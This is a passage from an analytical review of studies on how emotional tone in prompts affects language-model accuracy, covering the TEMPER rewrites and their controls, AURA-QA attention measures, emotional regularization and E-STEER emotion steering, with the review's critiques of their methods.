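| MultiArith, open | 86.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| MultiArith, frontier | 98.6 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| ARC, open | 82.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| ARC, frontier | 96.3 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 96.9 |

Every model did worse on the emotional versions of GSM8K and ARC. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, reducing the open models' average drop on GSM8K from 5.1 points to 4.2. The researchers published confidence intervals for fourteen models with step-by-step prompts, and the interval for the drop excludes zero for thirteen of them on GSM8K and twelve on ARC. The drops for the other four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3) were not statistically significant.

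One of the errors was on a problem about how far Elvis ends up from his house after driving west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, both at 18 mph. He drives 5 × 18 = 90 miles west and 8 × 18 = 144 miles east, so he ends up 144 − 90 = 54 miles away. Qwen 2.5 3B gave this answer for the original, neutralized and padded versions. In the disgusted version, Elvis drives "a disgusting 5 hours" and has to "slobber his way back east", and the model answered 234. It correctly calculated the total distance driven (13 × 18) instead of the distance from his house.

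Disgust lowered scores the most, by an average of 6.4 points across all the models and datasets. Fear lowered them by 5.2 points, sadness by 4.1, anger by 2.6, surprise by 2.4 and joy by 1.9. Unpleasantness alone doesn't explain this order, since anger is also unpleasant but had less than half the effect of disgust. However, the angry rewrites may have been weaker, because annotators recognized only 55% of them as angry, compared with 94% for disgust.

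Models lost more points as the emotion grew stronger. When the researchers raised λ from 0.02 to 70, the average loss for four models grew from 2.8 to 17.5 points, counting only rewrites that kept the mathematics intact. Emotion may not explain the whole increase, because more than a third of the rewrites at the highest settings broke the problem, and the ones that survived the filter were probably harder to follow too.

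Dokme and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the errors in 1,866 failed answers that four small models gave to emotional problems. It attributed 49% to misreading a condition of the problem, 30% to distraction from key numbers or facts (which the researchers call "attention competition"), and 9% to stopping too early. Misread conditions were about as common among failures on neutralized and padded problems, so they seem to come from rewriting in general. Distraction was 2.2 times as common among failures on emotional problems as among failures on padded ones. The researchers emphasize the ratio of 6.7 relative to the original problems, but the padded versions are a better comparison. These labels describe the models' written reasoning, so they don't show that attention heads copied less information from the numbers.

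### Whether emotion is the cause

Padding hardly affected the average scores, which is the main evidence that emotion has an effect beyond that of rewording or length. The evidence is strongest for the eight smallest models, which lost 6.1 points on emotional versions of GSM8K problems but only 0.8 on padded ones.

The evidence that emotional framing hurts more than neutral rewording is much weaker on arithmetic for the four largest open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. On the same problems, these models lost an average of 3.0 points on emotional versions and 2.3 on padded ones, so most of their loss could come from rewording alone. The gap was wider on the science questions in ARC, where they lost 4.8 points to emotion and 1.4 to padding.

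Padding is also a fairly mild control. The padded Elvis problem keeps nearly every original word in the same order and adds adverbs such as "steadily", while the emotional translators rebuild the sentences. Dokme and colleagues therefore tried three more thorough rewrites on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One was in archaic, Shakespearean English, one was bureaucratic, and one was "gross but neutral", with a flat narrator and details such as decay and grime, but no emotion words.

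The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. They had GPT-4o mini rate how plausible each text was as a real user's question, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Perplexity | Naturalness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6 | 3.30 | – |
| Padded | 16.5 | 3.35 | about 0 |
| Emotional | 23.0 | 2.88 | about 3 |
| Gross but neutral | 22.1 | 1.74 | about 3.5 |
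| Archaic | 23.0 | 2.15 | none |
| Bureaucratic | 8.1 | 1.02 | −0.3 |

The archaic text was as unpredictable as the emotional text but did not lower accuracy, which is good evidence against the idea that any odd wording would do so. Accuracy rose slightly with the bureaucratic text, which was the least natural.

The gross but neutral text did as much harm as the emotional text, even though it contained no emotion words. Dokme and colleagues consider its content emotionally loaded and conclude that such content competes for the model's attention. This is plausible, since a description of rot could raise a model's disgust reading just as the mention of a dangerous dose of Tylenol raises its fear reading. But vivid, irrelevant details might distract a model even if they have nothing to do with emotion. In that case, disgust would be the most harmful emotion in *TEMPER* because disgusted rewrites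 contain the most distracting images.

Measuring the disgust reading on the gross versions would help decide between these explanations, as would a control with vivid but pleasant details, such as a brass band marching past while Elvis drives. The joy and surprise rewrites can be colourful too. For example, one surprised version of a problem about flour opens with a warning to readers to hold on to their mixing bowls. Those rewrites caused only small losses, which counts slightly against vividness alone as the explanation.

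### Whether the problems stay the same

The researchers may have exaggerated the effect by choosing the least similar of the acceptable rewrites, but probably not by much, because the candidates' similarity scores were within 1 to 3% of each other. The effect also appeared with other translators. With translators trained from Qwen and Mistral models, the open models lost an average of 3.4 to 4.6 points. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the emotional versions directly, four models lost 3.1 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MultiArith, but nothing on ARC. Dokme and colleagues attribute the ARC result to rewrites that weren't emotional enough.

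A more serious worry is that a rewrite can become ambiguous even if it keeps every number. One original problem asks how many people are going on a tour with three groups of 200 employees and seven guides for each group. The answer is 3 × 207 = 621. In the fearful version, the guides watch "from the shadows" and the question is how many people are "trapped on this tour", so a careful reader might well leave out the guides and answer 600.

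In another published example, children stand 8 to a row, with 7 rows for each of 5 schools, so the answer is 8 × 7 × 5 = 280. The fearful version, which the paper prints with some words omitted, has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools". Llama 3.1 8B answered 56, which Dokme and colleagues count as a skipped step. But the printed wording can be read as 7 rows in total, so 7 × 8 = 56 looks like a reasonable answer.

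An audit of all 2,400 emotional GSM8K rewrites found only three possible errors, all borderline, which suggests that the rewriting rarely changed the mathematics. But an audit for changed mathematics can miss questions that have only become less clear. When a frontier model loses only two points, a few unclear questions in every hundred would be enough to explain the loss.

The translator that neutralizes a text receives only the emotional version, so if a model can solve the neutralized text, the emotional version must have kept the necessary facts. Neutralization restored the right answer in 70% of the 6,388 cases in which a model solved the original but failed on the emotional version.

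This figure overstates how well neutralization works. Suppose a model solves a problem in about half of its possible wordings. If we pick a case where it solved the original and failed on the emotional version, it will still solve a third wording about half the time, even if emotion has no effect. A fairer baseline would be how often the model solves the same problem when it is worded in one of the other five emotions. Neutralization can also resolve an ambiguity by guesswork. The question in the neutralized tour problem is how many people "were on the tour", which includes the guides again.

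The average accuracies avoid the selection problem, but the results are more mixed. On GSM8K, neutralizing the emotional problems restored 3.9 of the 5.1 points the open models had lost, but only 0.8 of the 2.3 points the frontier models had lost. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on the originals and 95.8% on both the emotional and the neutralized versions. Dokme and colleagues reply that its loss is close to the noise level, which is fair, since 1.2 points is about five problems in 400. Still, padding did not lower the frontier models' accuracy on GSM8K, while neutralized text lowered it by 1.5 points. The remaining loss may well come from something the translators changed besides the emotion.

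On MultiArith, the open models did better on neutralized problems than on the originals. Mistral 7B rose from 52.0% to 61.3%. It also reached 59.3% on the padded versions and 81.3% on the originals when it reasoned step by step, so its low starting score probably had more to do with how it answered than with the arithmetic. Neutralized text is often plainer (the Elvis problem shrinks from 46 words to 35), so recovery can partly reflect simpler wording and doesn't precisely measure how much harm the emotion did.

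### Neutralization as a remedy

Whatever the cause, smaller models do better when an emotional question is rewritten in neutral words before they answer it. A small translator can do the rewriting without access to the model's hidden states.

Dokme and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy on eight models, a system prompt that told them to focus on the maths and disregard emotional or dramatic language. It nearly eliminated the loss for Mistral Small 24B, from 2.30 points to 0.09, and helped Llama 3.1 8B slightly. The loss grew for five other models, and for Qwen 2.5 3B it rose from 2.4 to 4.9 points. Neutralization recovered between 44% and 125% of the loss on the same eight models. A figure above 100% means that the neutralized version scored higher than the original.

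Neutralizing emotional wording may not be worthwhile for the strongest models. Before filtering, the translator altered the mathematics in 2.0 to 3.0% of its neutral rewrites, and emotional wording lowers these models' accuracy by about the same amount. Neutralizing would also remove tone that the answer sometimes depends on, as in the sarcastic passage about the punctual train.

### Emotional sentences next to a problem

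Most earlier experiments added an emotional phrase to the prompt without changing the problem. EmotionPrompt (2023) and NegativePrompt (2024), two of the best-known methods, did this to improve performance. NegativePrompt used negative phrases. Later results have been much weaker.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from six benchmarks, adding short first-person sentences such as "I feel like crying over this mess" before the questions. Accuracy usually stayed close to the baseline, especially in arithmetic and medicine. It varied most on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, where emotion is more likely to be relevant to the answer. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference, and sentences written by human volunteers had much the same effect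 as those written by GPT-4o.

At first sight this contradicts *TEMPER*. But Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the GSM8K problems themselves in an emotional tone, and that did lower accuracy. Averaging their results over four models gives the last two columns here, next to the *TEMPER* losses on the same benchmark, all in percentage points:

| Emotion | *TEMPER* rewrites | Zhao and colleagues' rewrites | Sentence before the problem |
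|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 6.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Disgust | 6.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Sadness | 4.7 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Anger | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Surprise | 2.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Joy | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Apart from surprise, the emotions rank in almost the same order of harm in both sets of rewrites. Different groups produced the sets and tested them on mostly different models, which suggests that the order isn't just noise. But surprise is one of the least harmful emotions in one set and easily the most harmful in the other, so how someone writes an emotional version can matter more than which emotion it expresses. The agreement could also come from errors in the rewriting. Dokme and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3 wrote rewrites directly, negative emotions sometimes led it to reverse a premise, such as by saying that someone earned nothing. If other rewriting models do the same, negative emotions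 will look more harmful in every study that uses such rewrites.

Zhao and colleagues blame the rewording rather than the emotion, but they had no neutral rewrites for comparison. The *TEMPER* controls suggest that rewording explains only part of the effect, at least for small models. The position of an added sentence made little difference, even when it came in the middle of the problem. The effect seems to depend on whether the emotional language is attached to the facts themselves, as in "a disgusting 5 hours". Complaining first and then stating the problem plainly may not make the answer worse.

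Near-zero averages can hide effects on individual questions. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network, EmotionRL, to choose one of the six emotions for each question, and it matched or beat the average score for a fixed emotion on five benchmarks. They take this as evidence that emotion carries a usable signal. It might, but any six different sentences will help on some questions and hurt on others, so the gain may not come from emotion. Training a network to choose among six neutral sentences would test this.

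Studies of politeness can easily mislead when their samples are small. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two questions out of 50. When they repeated the test in 2026, the scores were 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, compared polite, neutral and very rude prompts on three models and six subjects. Four of their 54 comparisons were statistically significant, and about three would be expected by chance. The largest difference was 3.2 points, for Llama 4 Scout on philosophy questions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that adding emotional wording to prompts changed accuracy by roughly 2% at most.

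Extreme tones can have larger effects. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a larger study also called *Mind Your Tone*, used 570 questions from 57 subjects. Threatening to destroy the model lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%, a bigger loss than any frontier model had in *TEMPER*. The same threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89.4% to 90.7%. Lavish praise lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 10.4 points. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone affects how much reasoning a model does or sets off its safety mechanisms, but they call this speculative. The neutral prompts had no added sentence, so the study can't separate the effect of a threat's tone from the effect of extra text.

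In the newest of these accuracy tests, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11 points and a small DeepSeek-R1 model lost 6. Llama's gain is hard to interpret because it started from about 44%, while Dokme and colleagues measured 84% for the same model on problems from the same set. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also raised Llama's score from 39% to 65% just by asking it to be warm, and they suggest that the longer prompt helped it to reason. An emotional sentence may have helped in the same way.

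### Harder problems and newer models

*TEMPER* probably understates how much emotion could affect a strong model on a hard task. GPT-5.4 gets 97% of the original GSM8K problems right, so on most of them it probably gives the right answer a much higher probability than any other. For four smaller models, the loss from emotional wording grew with the length of the original problem, from 2.5 points for problems under 30 words to 7.7 for those with 80 words or more. The effect of padding did not grow with length. ChatGPT-5-nano scored over 99% on Dobariya and Kumar's 50 easy questions whether the prompt was polite or very rude, but very rude prompts lowered its score by 4.4 points on the 570 harder ones.

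None of these accuracy studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, and research on more recent commercial models has mostly measured something other than accuracy. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that emotional stress lowered GPT-5's composite score on medical cases by 39%, while the scores of DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro rose. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) covers six commercial models, including flagships. When users expressed distress, the models' endorsement of rash decisions, such as quitting a stable job, rose from 18.6 to 31.5 points, although the facts and the number of turns were the same. Stronger models therefore still respond to emotion, but advice about a job has no single correct answer, so it can't show whether emotional wording causes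 calculation errors.

### How far the hidden states move

Dokme and colleagues averaged each text's final-layer hidden states over its tokens, then compared the versions. The neutralized versions were an average cosine distance of 0.07 from the originals, about a third of the distance for the emotional versions. A linear probe told emotional texts from all the others with 99.9% accuracy.

The probe's success is unsurprising because an ordinary text classifier recognizes the emotions in these rewrites about 99% of the time. Words such as "ugh" and "revolting" are strong clues.

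The distances are harder to interpret, because the average includes the emotional words themselves. If a problem has 40 tokens, all with the hidden state (1, 0), and a rewrite adds 20 emotional tokens with the state (0, 1), the average moves to (0.67, 0.33). That is a cosine distance of 0.11, even though the hidden states of the original 40 tokens haven't changed. Such a shift might not affect the calculation. The final layer is also a poor place to measure, since the model has done most of its work on the problem by then.

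Dokme and colleagues point out that disgust and fear caused both the largest shifts in the hidden states and the largest losses in accuracy. The other four emotions don't fit this pattern, since joy and surprise shifted the hidden states more than anger and sadness did but reduced accuracy less. If the shifts do cause errors, their direction must matter as well as their size.

The third premise is therefore likely but not established. Emotional wording changes the hidden states in a way that a linear probe can detect, but nobody has checked in these experiments how much of the change lies along emotion directions. To find out, researchers could extract the directions from unrelated texts, then measure the hidden states along them in the middle layers, at the tokens for "5 hours" and "8 hours" in the calm and disgusted versions of the Elvis problem. If the disgust reading is higher in the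 disgusted version, they could remove the excess while the model solves the problem and see whether it answers 54.

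## Attention and the separation of tone from content

Dokme and colleagues identified the "attention competition" failures in *TEMPER* from the models' written reasoning, so these failures can't show whether emotional wording interferes through attention. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman and colleagues measured attention directly as models processed passages in different tones. They also developed a training method meant to stop a passage's tone from affecting how a model represents its content.

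### The AURA-QA questions

The researchers built a reading test called AURA-QA, with 14,400 questions about human-written passages. There are 1,600 questions for each of nine tones: Ekman's six emotions, excitement, sarcasm and neutral. The passages come from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and the selection had four steps:

1. A classifier scored the tone of each sentence. The researchers kept a sentence if its most probable tone led the next by at least 0.25, and joined neighbouring sentences with the same tone into passages.
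2. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B each judged whether a passage mainly expressed that tone. It stayed only if all three agreed.
3. The same three models each wrote five questions per passage, with answers of one to three words.
4. A question stayed only if the model that wrote it could answer it and a smaller model from the same family could not.

In one passage, stony plains would soon disable a horse without shoes. The question is why unshod horses can't chase guanacos, and the answer is "stony plains" regardless of the narrator's mood.

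Without fine-tuning, accuracy on AURA-QA ranged from 48% on neutral passages to 31% on angry ones. This 17-point gap is much larger than the average losses in *TEMPER*, but it is weaker evidence of interference. *TEMPER* compares two wordings of the same problem, while AURA-QA compares different passages with different questions, so the questions about angry passages may just be harder.

The questions about angry passages may have been harder than those about neutral ones, which would explain why people also did worse on them. In a check of questions that had passed the filter, most annotators gave the expected answer to 47% of those about neutral passages and 37% of those about angry ones, the lowest rate of the nine tones. However, there were at most 75 questions per tone, so the difference could be chance, and anger might distract people too.

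The filter also makes difficulty hard to compare across tones. Suppose 5% of all questions have ambiguous answers that the model that wrote them can repeat but the smaller model always misses, and the smaller model misses another 10% of neutral questions and another 5% of angry ones for ordinary reasons. Ambiguous questions then make up a third of the neutral questions that remain and half of the angry ones. The angry questions were easier for the smaller model before filtering, but the ones that remain would probably be harder for a new model.

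The passages also differ in length. Neutral passages average 177 words, while the averages for the other tones range from 44 (disgust) to 77 (joy). The paper gives a limit of 150 words per passage, so at least some neutral passages exceed it. It isn't obvious whether the extra length raises or lowers accuracy. More text can make the answer harder to find, but it can also explain a situation that a short excerpt from a novel leaves unclear.

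The tone labels are also doubtful. The researchers had people judge a sample of passages, half of which the three models had accepted and half rejected. The majority verdicts of the models and the people matched 58% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance in such a sample. The researchers compare this with 63% agreement among people, but that figure counts only unanimous verdicts from three annotators, which is a harder test. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, and the annotators did no better on sarcasm, where they were unanimous on 25% of passages.

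Random labelling errors would usually shrink a difference between tones, so they are unlikely to have created this one. The bigger risk is that the labels partly reflect something other than tone, such as a book's genre or vocabulary.

Some questions are also about the emotion itself, such as what filled a character with fury. Zhao and colleagues found mostly small effects from added emotional sentences on benchmarks that included BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages. That is a reason not to treat the 17 points as the effect of emotion, though emotion within the passage could still have an effect.

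### Measuring attention

Reichman and colleagues describe attention patterns with several measures, chiefly entropy, centre-of-mass distance and locality. Entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its attention:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share that one token receives. If a head gives four tokens shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.94. Equal shares would raise it to 1.39, and it would be 0 if one token received everything.

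Centre-of-mass distance measures how far back a head attends on average. If a head at token 20 splits its attention equally between tokens 2 and 18, the average position is 10 and the distance is also 10. Locality measures how compact the attention is. It is low in this example, but would be high if the head split its attention equally among tokens 9, 10 and 11, even though the centre of mass would be the same.

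Sarcastic passages had the most distinctive pattern. Much of the attention went to a few tokens scattered through the passage, and several heads attended to the same ones. The researchers suggest that models attend to the words that signal irony while also keeping track of the literal meaning.

A classifier could predict a passage's tone with 86% accuracy from the attention measures alone. The measures also predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.75.

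But the measures don't show which words receive the attention. In the first example, the entropy would be 0.94 whether the 70% went to the answer or to an insult.

### Why two correlations are not enough

Attention can predict both tone and correctness even if tone has no effect on accuracy, so the two results do not establish that tone causes errors by changing attention.

One attention measure can predict tone and another can predict correctness even when anger does not reduce accuracy. Suppose entropy is high for every angry passage and low for every calm one, while centre-of-mass distance is short for half the passages of each tone. Suppose also that, regardless of tone, a model answers 60% of questions correctly when the distance is short and 20% when it is long. Entropy then predicts tone perfectly and distance predicts correctness quite well, but the model answers 40% of questions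 correctly in both tones.

In AURA-QA, accuracy differs by tone, but a common cause could explain the associations among tone, attention and accuracy. For example, angry passages might also tend to be more confusing, and confusing text could both scatter the model's attention and lead to wrong answers. If so, making the narrator calmer would not improve accuracy.

Length is an obvious candidate for such a cause because it changes entropy directly. If a passage becomes four times as long and its tokens keep the same mix of attention scores, entropy rises by ln 4, or 1.39, which takes it from 0.94 to 2.33 in the example. Neutral passages in AURA-QA are about four times as long as disgusted ones, so a difference of this size could appear even if tone had no effect on attention.

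The effect isn't peculiar to this example. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if all attention scores lie between −B and B, then

H ≥ ln n − 2B

where n is the number of tokens. With B fixed, entropy must eventually grow as text gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves the matching result for individual tokens, whose shares must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, and illustrates the spreading of attention in the heads of Gemma 2B.

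Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln n, doesn't fully correct for this. In the example, the ratio still rises from 0.68 to 0.84. Comparing passages of equal length would be safer.

Length alone can't explain the classifier's 86% accuracy, though. If the nine tones are equally common, a classifier that recognized every neutral passage by its length and guessed among the other eight tones would be right only 22% of the time. The actual classifier must also use other differences between the passages, which could include sentence structure, punctuation and period style as well as emotion.

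### Changing attention to test its effect

Researchers argued about what attention can explain long before anyone applied it to emotion. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested older text classifiers by shuffling their attention weights and by searching for very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. If such weights exist, the original ones may not explain much about the prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that this doesn't follow. On some of the datasets, a fixed attention pattern worked as well as a learned one, so changing the weights could be expected to make little difference there.

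High attention can also be a poor guide to a token's importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which removing tokens that received a lot of attention often had little effect, while removing tokens that received little attention sometimes caused serious failures.

A pattern that accompanies a behaviour can work against it, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. Models whose attention heads tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so attention predicted behaviour well. But when the researchers switched those heads off, they found that some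 types of head had been suppressing the nesting rule.

The emotion study needs a similar intervention. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. The researchers used attention patterns to predict whether StarCoder2 models would complete Java code correctly, with 55 to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Removing a few of the heads that the predictor picked out raised the models' accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse. The improvement is evidence that some of those heads contributed to the errors.

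A shift in attention towards irrelevant text may also be harmless. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied manipulative text wrapped around a request. The model's attention shifted towards this text by about the same amount whether or not the manipulation succeeded. Removing the output of selected attention heads changed the model's behaviour, but gentler adjustments had weak and inconsistent effects.

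For emotion, researchers could give a model calm and angry versions of the same passage, apply the attention shares from the calm version while the model reads the angry one, and see whether it recovers the right answer. They would also have to confirm that the intervention had shifted attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) includes this check, verifying that 16 to 24% of attention had shifted before testing for the predicted change in behaviour. If restoring attention didn't help, tone might still interfere through the hidden states.

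### Emotional regularization

Reichman and colleagues' training method works on hidden states rather than attention. It is meant to limit spillover, in which a change inside the emotion subspace at one layer spreads into other directions at later layers. For instance, anger in the subspace might cause layer 12 to alter the representation of a fact, such as who owes money to whom.

Emotional regularization trains the model on two versions of a passage, written in different tones and paired with the same question. Differences between the two versions' hidden states add to the loss only if they fall outside each layer's emotion subspace, so the model can still represent tone.

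The subspaces come from the SVD method that Reichman and colleagues had used in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. At each layer, the training method subtracts the mean hidden state and removes the emotional component:

h′ = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean, the columns of V are perpendicular directions that span the emotion subspace, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying by VVᵀ gives the part of the state in the subspace, so multiplying by I − VVᵀ gives the rest.

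The training loss is

L = L(answer) + λ × L(pair)

L(pair) = α × L(rel) + β × L(cos)

where L(answer) penalizes wrong answers and λ, α and β set the weight of each part. For remaining states a and b from the two versions, the terms in L(pair) are

L(rel) = ‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

L(cos) = 1 − the cosine similarity of a and b

with a tiny constant added to the first denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The method averages both terms over layers and passage tokens, and leaves out the tokens of the question.

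Suppose the mean is zero and each state has three numbers, the first of which represents the emotion subspace. A calm version has the state (1, 3, 4) and an angry one has (6, 4, 3). Removing the first number leaves (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their squared difference is 2 and their squared lengths add up to 50, so L(rel) is 0.04. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so L(cos) is also 0.04. The much larger difference in the first number, from 1 to 6, does not affect either value.

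The two terms differ when the hidden states have different lengths. If anger produced the state (6, 8) instead, it would point the same way as (3, 4), so L(cos) would be 0, but L(rel) would be 25/125, or 0.2. L(rel) can therefore penalize a change in tone that stretches a hidden state without changing its direction.

The formula as printed compares tokens by their position in the passage, but a rewrite rarely keeps each word in place. In the Elvis problem, for example, the sixth word is "house" in the original and "go" in the disgusted version. Making the hidden states of those two words more similar would not separate tone from content.

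In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a similar penalty to train a model to have the same hidden states for a prompt with and without an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. Training on every token position led to erratic behaviour, so they applied the penalty only to the identical text at the end of the two prompts. Gautam and colleagues likewise matched tokens in the text that their two prompts shared.

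### What the training achieved

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral and OLMo 2 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained on four question sets in turn: Natural Questions (search queries with neutral passages), TweetQA (tweets), FriendsQA (transcripts of the television series *Friends*) and AURA-QA. The rewritten passages came from an emotion translation model described in *Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024).

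The study compared training on the original passages, on rewrites in several tones, and on rewrites with regularization. For models trained on Natural Questions, rewrites with regularization raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 points over plain fine-tuning across all four test sets. Rewrites alone lowered it by 0.5 points, so more varied text alone doesn't explain the gain.

The results were much worse when the models both trained and tested on AURA-QA. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

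| Training on AURA-QA | Llama | Ministral | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 49.9 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Rewrites in several tones | 36.2 | 44.2 | 39.2 |
| Rewrites and regularization | 44.6 | 43.5 | 42.6 |

All three models did worse in-domain with regularization than with plain fine-tuning, by an average of 6.1 points, although the paper describes the in-domain gains as "limited". Most of the drop seems to come from the rewrites, which may have changed details that the short answers depended on. For Llama and OLMo 2, regularization recovered part of the loss. It may also have stopped the models from learning patterns specific to AURA-QA, since it improved all nine of their scores on the other test sets, by 5.9 points on average.

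Averaged over the three models and all four kinds of training data, regularization raised accuracy over plain fine-tuning by 2.4 points on Natural Questions, 2.8 on TweetQA and 6.2 on FriendsQA, but lowered it by 1.7 on AURA-QA. If regularization worked mainly by reducing emotional interference, one would expect little gain on neutral passages and a clear gain on AURA-QA.

The gain on FriendsQA also depends partly on one odd baseline. Ministral scored only 38.3% on FriendsQA after plain fine-tuning on it, compared with 48.6% after training on tweets. Regularization raised the 38.3% to 61.1%, but some of that improvement is probably due to a failed baseline run. Excluding this comparison, the average gain on FriendsQA is 4.7 points.

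### What better answers would prove

If a future version of emotional regularization improved every score, that would show that models can answer well while keeping most effects of tone inside the emotion subspace. Spillover still might not have caused the original errors, because training can improve a model for other reasons.

Irpan and colleagues' results support this concern. Their penalty had nothing to do with emotion, yet accuracy on unmodified questions also rose. They suggest that the training may have taught models to focus on relevant facts, or simply prepared them for multiple-choice questions. Emotional regularization could help in a similar way. Researchers could test this by applying its penalty to the whole hidden state, or to a random subspace of the same size as the emotion subspace. Reichman and colleagues instead varied which tones they paired during training, and found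 that the best pair differed between datasets.

Even a successful control would not show which part of the model carries the effect. Gautam and colleagues trained one model with separate penalties on attention, feed-forward activations and hidden states. At layer 13, the resulting changes had average cosine similarities of 0.75 in the attention outputs and 0.79 in the feed-forward outputs, far above those for ordinary fine-tuning or random vectors. So a penalty on one part of a model can produce much the same correction as a penalty on another.

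Better evidence would be a smaller accuracy gap between calm and angry versions of the same passages, with little change on the calm ones. The published results don't show this. Reichman and colleagues report that accuracy on AURA-QA still differed between tones after regularization.

Researchers could test for interference more directly, without training the model. Before developing their penalty, Irpan and colleagues copied hidden states from a clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B's run on a prompt that suggested a wrong answer. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying at a single layer raised it to 65%. The same experiment would work on two passages that state identical facts, one after a calm opening and the other after a furious one. If copying the hidden states for those facts from the calm run into the furious run corrected the answer, the furious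 opening must have disrupted the model's handling of them. Researchers could then test whether emotion was responsible by copying only the part of those states in the emotion subspace, with a random subspace as a control.

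## Steering a model along an emotion direction during an unrelated task

The fourth premise in the argument for interference is that moving a model's hidden states along an emotion direction changes how it computes the task. Steering tests this more directly than rewriting a problem does, because it changes only the hidden states and leaves the prompt the same. Extra words, ambiguous phrasing and vivid details therefore can't explain a change in accuracy, though steering too strongly can still cause one by disrupting the model's computation in general.

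### E-STEER

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report the widest-ranging experiment of this kind in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. Their method, E-STEER, adjusts valence, arousal and dominance separately. They applied it mainly to Qwen3 8B, at the output of block 17, about halfway through the model.

To find the directions, the researchers gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels. A sparse autoencoder split the hidden states into features. For each scale, the researchers took the 50 features whose activity differed most within pairs, and kept those that differed consistently. The kept features define a direction d, and steering then works in effect as follows:

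h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × (δ / δ_max) × d / ‖d‖

Here δ is the steering setting, from −10 to 10, and α is an overall strength. If δ_max is 10 and α is 1, a setting of +3 moves the hidden state by 30% of its length. The paper doesn't state α, so the size of the change at each setting can't be calculated. The printed formula also includes the sign of δ twice, so −3 and +3 would change the hidden state in the same way. The results at those settings differ, so the code presumably doesn't match the printed formula.

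The features control tone. When the model continued short stories, a separate analyser's scores for the text correlated with the settings at 0.98 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.92 for dominance. The analyser is much more accurate for valence than for the other two scales, since its scores on human-labelled text correlated with the labels at 0.85 for valence, 0.55 for arousal and 0.51 for dominance.

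Sun and colleagues then steered the model while it worked on logic puzzles (LogiQA 2.0), programming problems (HumanEval) and competition mathematics (MATH). On all three scales, accuracy followed an inverted U, with the best results at moderate settings:

| Scale | Best setting | Gain over neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Positive, moving towards neutral on harder tasks | 3.4% on average |
| Arousal | +3 | 4.7% |
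| Dominance | −6 on easier tasks, about +3 on harder ones | Up to 14.5% |

The researchers relate the curves to findings in psychology, where performance often peaks at moderate arousal. But general damage to the model would also produce an inverted U. If steering in either direction does harm, and stronger steering does more, accuracy will be highest near zero and fall on both sides. Damage can't explain a peak away from zero, so the evidence for a helpful effect is the gains in the table.

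Those gains are relative, so they look larger than the same changes in percentage points. In a repeat of the logic test with random sampling of the model's answers, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.7%, which the paper reports as a 5.6% improvement. Starting from 57.5%, gains of 3.4% and 4.7% would be about 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points.

### The random-feature control

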